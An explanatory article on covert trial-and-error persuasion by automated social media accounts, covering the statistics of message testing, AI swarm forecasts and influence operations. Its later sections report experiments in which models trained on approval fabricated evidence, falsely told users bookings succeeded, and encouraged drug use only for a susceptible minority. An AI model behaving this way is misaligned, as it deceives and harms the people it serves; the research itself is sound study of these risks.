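# Live trial-and-error persuasion of real audiences by automated accounts

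## What live persuasion testing is

Live persuasion testing means posting messages to a real audience, measuring how people respond, and using the results to choose or write the next messages. Advertisers do something similar every day. Researchers who study AI and elections worry about a version that uses automated accounts, which are social media accounts whose posts are written or sent by software, with or without a person approving each one. The software may be a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write fluent prose on request. The testing is covert when nobody tells the audience that an account is automated, that it aims to persuade, or that a test is under way.

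The practice has four steps: post, measure, select and revise. Suppose a town is about to vote on a small sales tax to repair its roads, and a supporter of the tax controls thirty automated accounts in the town's online groups. The accounts post three arguments: that potholes already cost drivers money, that a neighbouring town passed the same tax without trouble, and that repairs will cost more next year. About 1,000 people see each argument. The supporter counts the replies that agree and finds 30 for the potholes, 50 for the neighbouring town and 60 for the rising cost. The supporter keeps the argument about rising cost, asks a language model for ten new versions, and posts those. The steps form a feedback loop because the count changes what the accounts post next.

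The supporter may well have picked the wrong argument. Agreement was 6% for the winner and 5% for the runner-up, a gap of one percentage point. (In relative terms, 6% is a fifth more than 5%, so it matters which figure a researcher gives.) Chance alone can produce a gap of that size. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about one point in favour of the runner-up to three points in favour of the winner. If the same study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

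An argument may also win because of who saw it, for example if it was posted in a group full of cyclists, who dislike potholes more than most. Randomisation addresses this by letting chance decide who sees which version, so that the groups differ only by accident in everything else. A control group, whose members see no argument or one on an unrelated subject, shows what would have happened anyway. Without a control group, the supporter cannot tell converts from people who liked the tax all along. A careless operator who skips all of this and picks the version with the highest count is still doing live persuasion testing, but doing it badly.

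### Studies, advertisements and spam

A one-off persuasion study uses the same statistics but stops after the measurement. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Participants were randomly assigned to watch a video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition, to have a written conversation with a chatbot arguing the same, or to watch a video on an unrelated subject as a control. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later the gain was about 5 points. The chatbot's immediate effect was 0.36 points on a five-point opinion scale, averaged over three questions, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.31 to 0.42.

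Because studies use different scales, researchers often restate such shifts in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely opinions in a group are spread. If opinions follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points.

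The people in this experiment had signed up for research, although one group chatted with a bot that introduced itself as a human. Nobody used their answers to pick the most persuasive messages for another round. The line between this experiment and live persuasion testing is still a little blurred, because Chen and colleagues ran four pilot studies beforehand and read the transcripts to see whether the chatbots seemed persuasive, which is a small feedback loop.

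Advertisers deliberately use audience responses to improve their advertisements. In an A/B test, they show different versions of an advertisement to randomly chosen groups and compare the responses. Meta, the owner of Facebook, offers them a controlled test of two to five versions. A team at Meta also used such results to fine-tune a language model, which means giving an already trained model extra training on a narrower task. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) gathered past advertisements that differed only in their text and trained one model to predict which text of a pair had drawn more clicks. They then fine-tuned a second model, which writes the advertisements, to be more likely to produce text with a high predicted score.

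A ten-week experiment in 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either a model fine-tuned on clicks or a control model trained only to imitate good advertisements. Click rates were 6.7% higher in relative terms with the model trained on clicks, so a rate of 3% would become about 3.2%. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time.

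This is mechanically hard to distinguish from live persuasion testing, but the two differ in disclosure. A Facebook user who sees an advertisement for a bookshop knows that the bookshop wants customers, even without knowing that other people are seeing different wording, but a reader of the thirty accounts in the tax example thinks that thirty neighbours like the tax.

Mass posting, by contrast, is often covert, but its operators ignore the response. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science*, discusses the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose operators copy articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that the main audience is the crawlers that collect training text for language models. Such an operation has almost no human response to learn from, however large it is.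 Accounts that repost centrally written messages on a fixed schedule also learn nothing from their audience. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) excludes them from its definition of a swarm because they do not adapt.

### What to ask of any case

These comparisons suggest three questions. Did anyone tell the audience about the test? Did the accounts use the audience's responses to adjust later messages? Did anyone measure whether people changed their minds, or only a proxy such as likes or clicks?

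Disclosure can be partial, as the chatbot posing as a human and the bookshop advertisement show. People may know that they are in a study but not whom they are talking to, or they may know who is talking and be unaware of the test. It is useful to establish which of these facts the audience knew in each case.

It is harder for an outsider to find out whether the loop closed, because the evidence is usually in the operator's own records. Varied wording is weak evidence of testing, since operators also vary their wording to evade detectors that look for copied text. Closing the loop doesn't require sophisticated software. A person can do it by checking the like counts each evening and telling a language model to write more of whatever did best.

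Proxies cause the most trouble in judging effects. Jiang and colleagues say they trained on clicks because purchases, the outcome advertisers care about, are too rare to give a clean signal. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely match the attitude change it produces. The University of Zurich researchers who covertly posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview counted deltas, which users there award to comments that changed their view. A delta is closer to a changed mind than a click is, but it still depends on what people choose to declare in public.

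Some operators may not be trying to change minds at all. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University argue this about Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation (a coordinated effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it). In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, they describe tracking eleven invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Before the stories appeared, hardly anyone had used words like "Cartier" or "yacht" with his name, so the researchers could measure how far each story spread on X. In the week after its release, a story made up on average about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy there.

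Linvill thinks this share of the conversation was the goal, because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. If so, the operators were aiming for something a psychologist would see as only a proxy for persuasion, and a campaign could meet their goal without changing anyone's mind. The Clemson figure is the researchers' own count, so it doesn't show whether the Russian operators also kept count or used the results to write their next story.

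### What language models changed

OpenAI warned in 2023 that language models could lower the cost of influence operations and put them within reach of new actors. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) says that before language models, bots were repetitive and bad at conversation, while human operators wrote more plausible posts but were slow and expensive. Testing many versions of a message took a lot of work with either method.

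Writing the versions is now the easy part of live persuasion testing. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small models running on ordinary hardware can produce coherent political messages in the voice of an assigned character, and that software can score the results without human raters. These scores are a model's ratings of the messages and don't directly measure how readers will respond. When the models had to answer counter-arguments, their replies stuck more closely to the assigned ideology and extreme content became more common.

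Replying to individuals has become cheap too. In the tuition experiment, the typical conversation took five turns and about 260 words from the chatbot. When Chen and colleagues later ran chatbot conversations with people recruited through Facebook's parent company, computing cost about five cents per conversation, less than a human canvasser would be paid. The operator also learns more from a person's reply than from a like, because people who argue back often explain what failed to convince them.

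Fake accounts were already cheap before language models. Platforms ask for a phone number when someone registers, and a grey market sells the verification. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $0.26 per verification in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo identification is required. At the British price, a thousand verifications cost about $100. Some verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Language models made it practical to give each of a thousand accounts its own voice and keep it talking, but they did not lower verification prices.

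Getting people's attention is still expensive compared with running the model. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on advertisements inviting people to talk to their chatbot and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68 in total, including five cents for the model. Automated accounts can avoid much of this expense by joining existing discussions, and the researchers acknowledge that flooding social media might be cheaper than recruiting people to chat. However, reaching people does not necessarily persuade them. By October 2026 Iranian state propagandists were using a commercial language model to plan their campaigns, but DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still treated the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

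### The swarm forecast

A language model on its own only returns text. When it is connected to memory, tools and a platform account, it becomes an AI agent, which can carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. In the *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of such agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people and platforms, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. They forecast that, with enough signals, swarms could run "millions of micro-A/B tests", spread the best-performing versions almost instantly, and so improve far faster than people can. They also suggest a rate of thousands of experiments an hour.

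Schroeder and colleagues support their case partly by comparison with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation whose staff ran accounts on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of the limits that human labour puts on cost, pace and repetition, which they say AI can help operators overcome. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and they call the harms they describe conditional. But the figures could also mean that the agency's problem was reach, since better wording has no effect on people who never see it. Faster testing would then have helped only if it had also taught the operators how to reach more people.

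The phrase "with sufficient signals" also matters a great deal. Software can write a million variants overnight, but each test uses up readers. An experimenter needs roughly 8,000 readers per version to tell a 5% response from a 6% response with reasonable reliability, so a million such two-version tests would take about 16 billion readings. Swarms could manage with far fewer if the differences between messages are large, or if their operators can tolerate frequent mistakes. Experiments can measure how large those differences tend to be.

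In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder and a different group of co-authors found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of increasing autonomy. At the first, people use AI to draft posts, and at the second, they direct sets of distinct fake personas. At the third, agents change their messages in response to engagement with less supervision, and at the fourth, swarms revise their own goals. They expect mixed teams of people and software to arrive before autonomous swarms do. A mixed team can already test messages on a live audience and adjust them, with a person reading the engagement counts and a model writing the next batch.

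## How much a message gains from being tested on an audience

People who post several versions of a message and keep the one with the most responses usually end up with a better message than if they had picked one at random. The improvement is smaller than the counts suggest, because the top version tends to owe its lead partly to luck. How much of the lead is real depends on the number of versions, how much they truly differ in effectiveness, and how noisy the counts are.

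### Choosing the best of twenty

Suppose the supporter of the road tax drops the first three arguments and asks a language model for 20 new messages. Each message has a true response rate, the share of readers who would respond if a huge number of people saw it. The true rates average 5% with a standard deviation, σ, of one percentage point, so about two-thirds of them lie between 4% and 6%.

The supporter shows each message to 500 randomly chosen readers. A message with a true response rate of 5% will draw 25 responses on average, but could easily draw 20 or 30. The sampling error in the measured rate has a standard deviation, s, of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 0.97 percentage points, so chance affects the measured rates about as much as message quality does.

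If the true rates and the errors both follow bell curves, the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), here about 1.4 points. The largest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) is 1.87 on average. The winning message will then appear to be 1.87 × 1.4, or about 2.6 points, better than the average message. But on average only a fraction σ² / (σ² + s²) of that lead is real, which is about half in this case, so the winner is truly about 1.3 points better. Multiplying these steps together gives a formula for any number of messages, K:

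true gain = (expected maximum of K standard normal draws) × σ² / √(σ² + s²)

The supporter sees a response rate of about 7.6% in the test and gets about 6.3% afterwards. This gap is called the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler called a closely related effect the "optimizer's curse". They reran their simulations after finding an error, and their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows that the expected disappointment shrank as the true values of the options moved further apart.

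Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the winner's curse from regret, which is how much worse the chosen message is than the best one available. In the tax example, the truly best of the 20 messages is on average 1.87 points above the mean, and the chosen message is about 1.34 points above the mean, so the regret is about 0.5 points. Regret depends only on which message the supporter picks, and the inflated score doesn't make that choice worse, so a supporter who ignores the winner's curse still gets a better message.

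The winner's curse matters to anyone who uses the winner's score to judge how well the testing worked, such as an investigator reading an operator's leaked results. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new readers. Another is cross-fitting, which means choosing the winner with one part of the data, estimating its effect with another, and then swapping the parts. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting gives the least biased estimate when messages perform similarly, but that the uncorrected score does best when the differences between them are large.

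### More views, more variants or more variety

The formula shows what the supporter would gain by changing the test. The top row of the table is the original example.

| Messages | Views per message | σ (points) | Winner's apparent lead (points) | Winner's true lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 500 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
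| 20 | 500 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 500 | 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Extra views help, but with 20 messages the true lead can't rise above 1.87 points however many people see them. Extra messages also help if each one still gets 500 views, but 100 messages then need 50,000 views instead of 10,000. If the supporter spreads only 10,000 views over 100 messages, the true lead falls to about one point while the apparent lead grows to six, although the bell curve is only a rough approximation with so few views per message. About 20 messages is close to the best use of 10,000 views at this level of variety.

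Variety among the messages makes the largest difference. Halving σ removes about two-thirds of the gain, and doubling it multiplies the gain by two and a half. This limits how much a language model can contribute by rewording, because twenty paraphrases of one argument may barely differ in their effect, and the test then picks the winner mostly by luck. A second round of testing has the same problem. If the supporter asks for 20 rewrites of the winner, and they are as good as the original on average with a σ of 0.5, the second round adds about 0.4 points instead of another 1.3.

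If swarms run millions of small tests, as forecast, the gain would grow much more slowly than the number of messages tested. The expected maximum of a million standard normal draws is about 4.9, compared with 1.87 for 20 draws. If message effects still follow a bell curve at such extremes, testing 50,000 times as many messages would give only 2.6 times the gain, even with perfect measurement.

But an operator needs fewer readers than a scientist, who would need the 8,000 per version mentioned earlier to establish that a 6% response rate really differs from 5%. The operator only wants the most responses overall, and Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, calculated the best test size for that goal. For two messages and equal groups, their formula for the gain is the same as the one above.

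Researchers estimated the spread of click rates from 2,101 past website tests, then planned a test of two pages for a site expecting 100,000 visitors. A conventional significance test would use 18,468 visitors per page, but the test that produced the most clicks used 2,284 per page. It chose the worse page 10% of the time but still captured about 91% of the possible gain over choosing at random, because mistakes are most likely when the two pages are almost equally good. The larger test lost 476 clicks by showing the worse page to too many people.

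### Tests that adapt as they run

A fixed A/B test sends a set share of readers to each version until the test ends, while an adaptive test sends more readers to the versions that are doing well. Statisticians call the underlying problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Trying the other machines helps the gambler learn which one pays best, but it leaves fewer pulls for the machine that looks best so far.

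One common solution is Thompson sampling, which Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) present in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* as a way to balance immediate performance against gaining information that may improve later performance. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) traces the method to a 1933 paper on assigning treatments in medical trials and describes its later use in online advertising.

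Before the test, the software treats every response rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible for each of the supporter's original three arguments. It narrows the range of plausible rates as responses come in. (Formally, each argument's rate has a Beta distribution whose two parameters are one plus the number of responses and one plus the number of non-responses.) For each new reader, the software draws a rate at random from each argument's distribution and shows the argument with the highest draw. It then records whether the reader responded and updates that argument's distribution. An argument's chance of being shown therefore equals the current probability that it has the highest response rate.

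After about 1,000 views each, the arguments about potholes, the neighbouring town and rising costs had 30, 50 and 60 agreeing replies. Thompson sampling would show about 830 of the next 1,000 readers the rising-cost argument, about 170 the neighbouring-town argument and hardly anyone the pothole argument. A fixed test would keep showing the pothole argument to a third of readers. If about 5% of the readers shown each of the two leading arguments then replied in agreement, the share shown the rising-cost argument would fall to about 73% in the following batch, because there would be weaker evidence that its early lead was real.

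Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, compared Thompson sampling with a fixed test in 10,000 simulated experiments per scenario, each with nine versions and 1,000 people in ten batches. When one version had a 20% success rate and the rest 10%, Thompson sampling found the best one 96.8% of the time and the fixed test 90.9%. When the best version's rate was only 11%, Thompson sampling found it 19.3% of the time and the fixed test 18.0%. A random guess among the nine versions would be right 11% of the time, so neither method was much use when the versions hardly differed.

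*Adaptive Experimental Design* also reports a test of Thompson sampling, which assigns more people to the wordings that are doing better, on 1,000 paid online participants. They were asked whether they would vote for differently worded ballot measures. For a law on union membership, one wording soon pulled ahead and ended up with 721 participants and a 91% probability of being the best. For the minimum wage, no wording stood out, and the leader had only a 22% probability of being the best. In simulations based on the minimum-wage results, the adaptive design picked the top wording 47% of the time and a fixed design did so 36.5% of the time, according to the corrected figures in *Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design*.

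Adaptive testing does not remove the winner's curse. The errata give an example with two messages, three readers and a true success rate of 50% for both messages. The apparent winner's measured success rate averages 75% in a fixed test and 70.8% in an adaptive one. The adaptive test also biases each message's measured rate downward, to an average of 45.8%, because a message with an unlucky start is shown to fewer readers and its rate has less chance to recover.

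Changes over time can also mislead an adaptive test. If a bridge closes halfway through the campaign and every argument for the tax starts doing better, the leading argument will get most of its readers after the closure and look better than it is. *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide from the research network EGAP, suggests assigning some readers in every period according to a fixed design so that researchers can detect and correct the problem.

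Adapting a test as results come in gains little when there are only two versions. In the website example, Feit and Berman found that Thompson sampling produced 136 more clicks per 100,000 visitors than their short fixed test. The advantage was larger with more versions. Adapting also requires control over who sees what. An advertising platform can choose a message for each reader, while everyone in a public thread sees the same posts. An operator of automated accounts can vary the message between threads, but readers in a thread influence each other, so 20 threads with 500 readers each provide much less information than 10,000 separate readers.

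### What campaigns found when they tested their own advertisements

The value of σ in the tax example is invented. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) estimates it for real political advertisements. The paper uses every test of a candidate-persuasion video that the company Swayable ran during the 2018 and 2020 American elections, so campaigns couldn't hide their failures. These 146 experiments tested 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, on more than 500,000 respondents. Four authors declared a financial interest in Swayable, but the academics analysed the raw data independently and were free to publish whatever they found.

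In each experiment, people recruited online watched one of the advertisements or an unrelated public service video, for example about texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. The average advertisement moved this rating by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below presidential level, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. After removing sampling noise, the researchers estimated that the advertisements' true effects had standard deviations of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation in the 2020 races below presidential level starts at zero, so those advertisements may all have been equally persuasive.

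A typical advertisement was therefore about 50% more or less effective than the average one. This relative difference is large but hard to detect when the effects are so small. The presidential tests had about 717 respondents per advertisement. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 25 points after adjusting for party and similar factors, s is about 0.9 points, three times σ. By the selection formula, the top-scoring advertisement of five would then appear 1.1 points better than average but actually be about 0.1 points better.

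Larger tests produce much larger gains. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns that paid $15,000 to produce each advertisement and $2.50 for each test respondent, and that won one vote for every $200 spent on untested advertising. Spending about 10–13% of the media budget on testing worked best. With a $1 million budget, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 the campaign would have won without it. With $5 million, it added 15,197 votes to 25,000. At those prices, 12% of the larger budget could pay for 15 advertisements, each tested on 10,000 respondents, far more than the archive's tests had.

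The simulations assume that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion between a survey and the real world. As far as Hewitt and colleagues knew, nobody had tested this. An advertisement that wins in a survey might fade faster than the others, and the fading can be considerable. The tuition chatbot's effect fell from 13 points to 5 in five weeks. Somewhat reassuringly, when Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed other studies, they found that policy advertisements that did better in a first test also tended to do better six months later. But both tests were surveys, in which people watch a video because they are asked to. On a social media site, they can scroll past it or read a reply that rebuts it.

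Campaigns also can't rely on general rules instead of testing. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. Only one of 39 comparisons gave a consistent and statistically significant result across elections. Pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but had no such consistent effect on vote choice. If what works changes from one election to the next, feedback gathered during a campaign is more useful than lessons from the last one, and that would apply to a covert operator as well.

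Message testing has spread, and Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* reports tests for "the overwhelming majority" of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. The company highlights its top 10% of advertisements, which it says can persuade on any topic. Unless it corrected their scores or retested them, the winner's curse will have made these advertisements look better than they are.

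### What a model learned from clicks

Every survey answer costs money, whereas clicks are a by-product of posting. The Meta advertising trial used a large number of clicks to train a language model. Jiang and colleagues trained the scoring model on about 7 million pairs of advertisements, using only texts that people had seen at least 2,000 times. It picked the text with more clicks in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak accuracy, although in some of the pairs it got wrong, the worse text will have received more clicks by chance.

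The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the writing model to earn higher scores. Scores kept rising during training, but after a while the writing became irrelevant or repetitive because the writing model had started to exploit mistakes in the scoring model. The researchers added a penalty for length, monitored the training with a second scoring model and had people compare some of the texts. They then chose a version from before the quality dropped and named it AdLlama.

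The 6.7% relative gain in click rates in the ten-week trial has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be trivial or about twice the estimate. The trial did not compare AdLlama with human writers working alone.

Advertisers who had AdLlama also created more versions of their advertisements, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, without creating more advertisements. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so some of the improvement could come from having more versions to choose from rather than from better versions. The trial can't separate the two effects, because Jiang and colleagues randomised which model each advertiser received, not how many versions the advertiser used.

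AdLlama learned from a fixed set of past results in a single round. Jiang and colleagues suggest training it further on the performance of its own advertisements, but their trial did not measure what repeated rounds would add.

The trial also does not show whether anyone changed their mind or bought anything. Choosing messages by a proxy helps only to the extent that the proxy is correlated with the real goal. If the supporter of the road tax keeps the message with the most replies, an insult aimed at the tax's opponents might win easily, because it makes them furious enough to reply.

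The selection formula can account for response rate being an imperfect measure of persuasion. In the example with 20 messages, the winner's true response rate is about 1.3 standard deviations above average. The expected gain in persuasion is 1.3 times the standard deviation of the messages' persuasive effects, multiplied by the correlation between response rate and persuasive effect. If persuasive effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in the presidential advertisements, a correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of 0.2 points and a correlation of zero gives no gain. A correlation of −0.5, meaning that messages with higher response rates tend to persuade less, makes the chosen message 0.2 points less persuasive than average. More views make the measured response rates more accurate but don't change the correlation, so when the correlation is negative, more views tend to make the chosen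 message less persuasive.

An operator can't estimate the correlation between clicks and changes in opinion from click counts alone. They would also have to measure opinions, for example by paying for survey respondents at about $2.50 each. An operator who skips this step may become very good at collecting clicks and replies without knowing whether anyone has changed their mind.

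## Simulated audiences and models trained to please them

Researchers can give a model feedback on its writing without involving the public by having other language models play the audience. This costs little and deceives nobody, and it can show what a model learns to write when it is rewarded only for approval. It is weaker evidence of how people would respond, because every reaction comes from a language model.

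### Winning over twenty simulated people

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, and in each role it read both messages, wrote down its thoughts and picked a message.

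El and Zou tried two ways of training the model on these reactions. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In a method they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's written thoughts, which contain hints about why the audience preferred a message.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per setting. A model that had learned nothing useful would win half the contests. GPT-4o also checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback.

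| Setting | Model | Contests won | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
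| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the election statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

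The paper's abstract makes the trade-off sound neater than it was. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but there were no real sales. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above 50%, while the 14.0% comes from a different version of Llama, trained with text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, does come from a single model, and means that about 49 of 1,024 posts contained disinformation, up from about 17.

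Lying can't explain most of the gains either, unless GPT-4o missed most of the false claims. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of their contests, 5.9 points more than half, but the share that misrepresented the product rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points.

The harms also depended on how the simulated audience was described. When El and Zou described people by age, sex, education and income instead of by life story, the trained models still won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

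Fabrication increased much more in a later experiment that rewarded models directly for changing a simulated person's belief. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict, using a fixed list of permitted evidence. After each turn the juror reported a probability of conviction, and the prosecutor's reward was the total increase in that probability. Another model could then count the prosecutor's claims that weren't on the list.

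When a stubborn juror started at a probability of 10%, an untrained Qwen3-4B raised it by 49 percentage points on average. After 100 training steps, the model raised it by 86 points, and its invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. The tactics most strongly associated with persuading a juror included misrepresentation and fabrication, but also logical arguments. The reward did not favor honest tactics over dishonest ones.

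Wei and colleagues found that a penalty for misconduct cut the number of misleading or coercive tactics by more than half, though the model then gained much less persuasiveness from training. Teaching the model to recognise fabricated evidence made it nearly perfect at spotting fabrications, but it kept using about as many of these tactics as before.

### Behaving badly with only a few users

A model can also learn to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly collected ratings for the newest version of the model and trained it towards the replies that users liked.

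In one setting, a booking assistant's booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds, although it had almost always given responsible advice before training.

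The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving everyone else sound advice.

Training can produce this behavior without the model having a plan or a hidden rule about vulnerable people. A language model calculates its reply from the text it receives, which in this case included a description of the user. Suppose that, out of 100 users, two give a thumbs-up for encouragement and the other 98 for sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up. It can get all 100 only by responding differently to the two, so training strengthens any link between clues in their descriptions and the replies they like. The descriptions in the main experiment hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when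 the researchers removed that hint.

Such a model is hard to detect. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of the 2%. Williams and colleagues found that the model scored about the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Removing harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant started talking users out of their trips instead.

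Automated accounts could develop the same habit when they reply to individuals, whose earlier posts give many clues about what they respond to. An operator who sought only more approval might end up with accounts that argue politely with most people and frighten the few who respond to fear. Accounts have less opportunity to do this in a post that everyone sees.

The experiment can't show how many real users reward harmful behaviour, because the researchers decided which behaviour the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users do, which seems a reasonable assumption.

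OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem with real users. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. Users in a small A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and released the update. The model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI started withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

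OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, but it had changed several things at once, so the size of their effect is unknown. The company described a model that was eager to please in general, not one that singled out a few people. Even so, the episode shows that a model can do well in an A/B test with real people and still be bad for them.

### A complete campaign in simulation

IO Factory simulates a whole influence operation rather than individual messages. In the main experiments, Olejnik and colleagues put 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operator accounts on an artificial social network with followers, feeds and search. A manager program sends the operators private instructions but can't post. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, chooses what the accounts do and writes their posts.

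The campaign has ten phases. The operators study the population (reconnaissance), draft storylines (narrative design) and set up their accounts (infrastructure). They publish the first campaign posts (content production), pass each other's material along (laundering), join civilians' conversations (integration) and post at full strength (amplification). They then step back while the material circulates (absorption). The manager reviews progress (adaptation), and the program calculates the final results (evaluation).

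During adaptation, the manager receives a summary of recent activity and of how far civilians' opinions have moved. It can then revise its instructions or send the campaign back to an earlier phase, and the operators use the new instructions to write their next posts. Real operators can't look up their audience's opinions this way.

Each civilian holds an opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. When a civilian sees a post, a language model rates its relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and how confident it is in its reading. If the post qualifies, a fixed formula changes the opinion:

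change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's susceptibility × repetition weight × rate for the topic × direction × confidence

Suppose a post has a persuasiveness of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.8, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.5, the rate is 0.1 and the other terms are 1. The civilian's opinion then moves by 0.024 points. The repetition weight shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post again.

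Olejnik and colleagues compared 13 runs of each campaign with matching runs that had no operators or manager. One campaign, which promoted two causes at once, raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three differences were far larger than chance would plausibly produce, but they are small on a ten-point scale, considering that about half the civilians interacted with an operator and the program processed about 50 to 60 exposures per civilian for each topic.

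The formula assumes that persuasive posts change minds, so the experiment can't test whether they do. If the formula used a higher rate for a topic, the same posts would look more effective. Olejnik and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate real-world persuasion.

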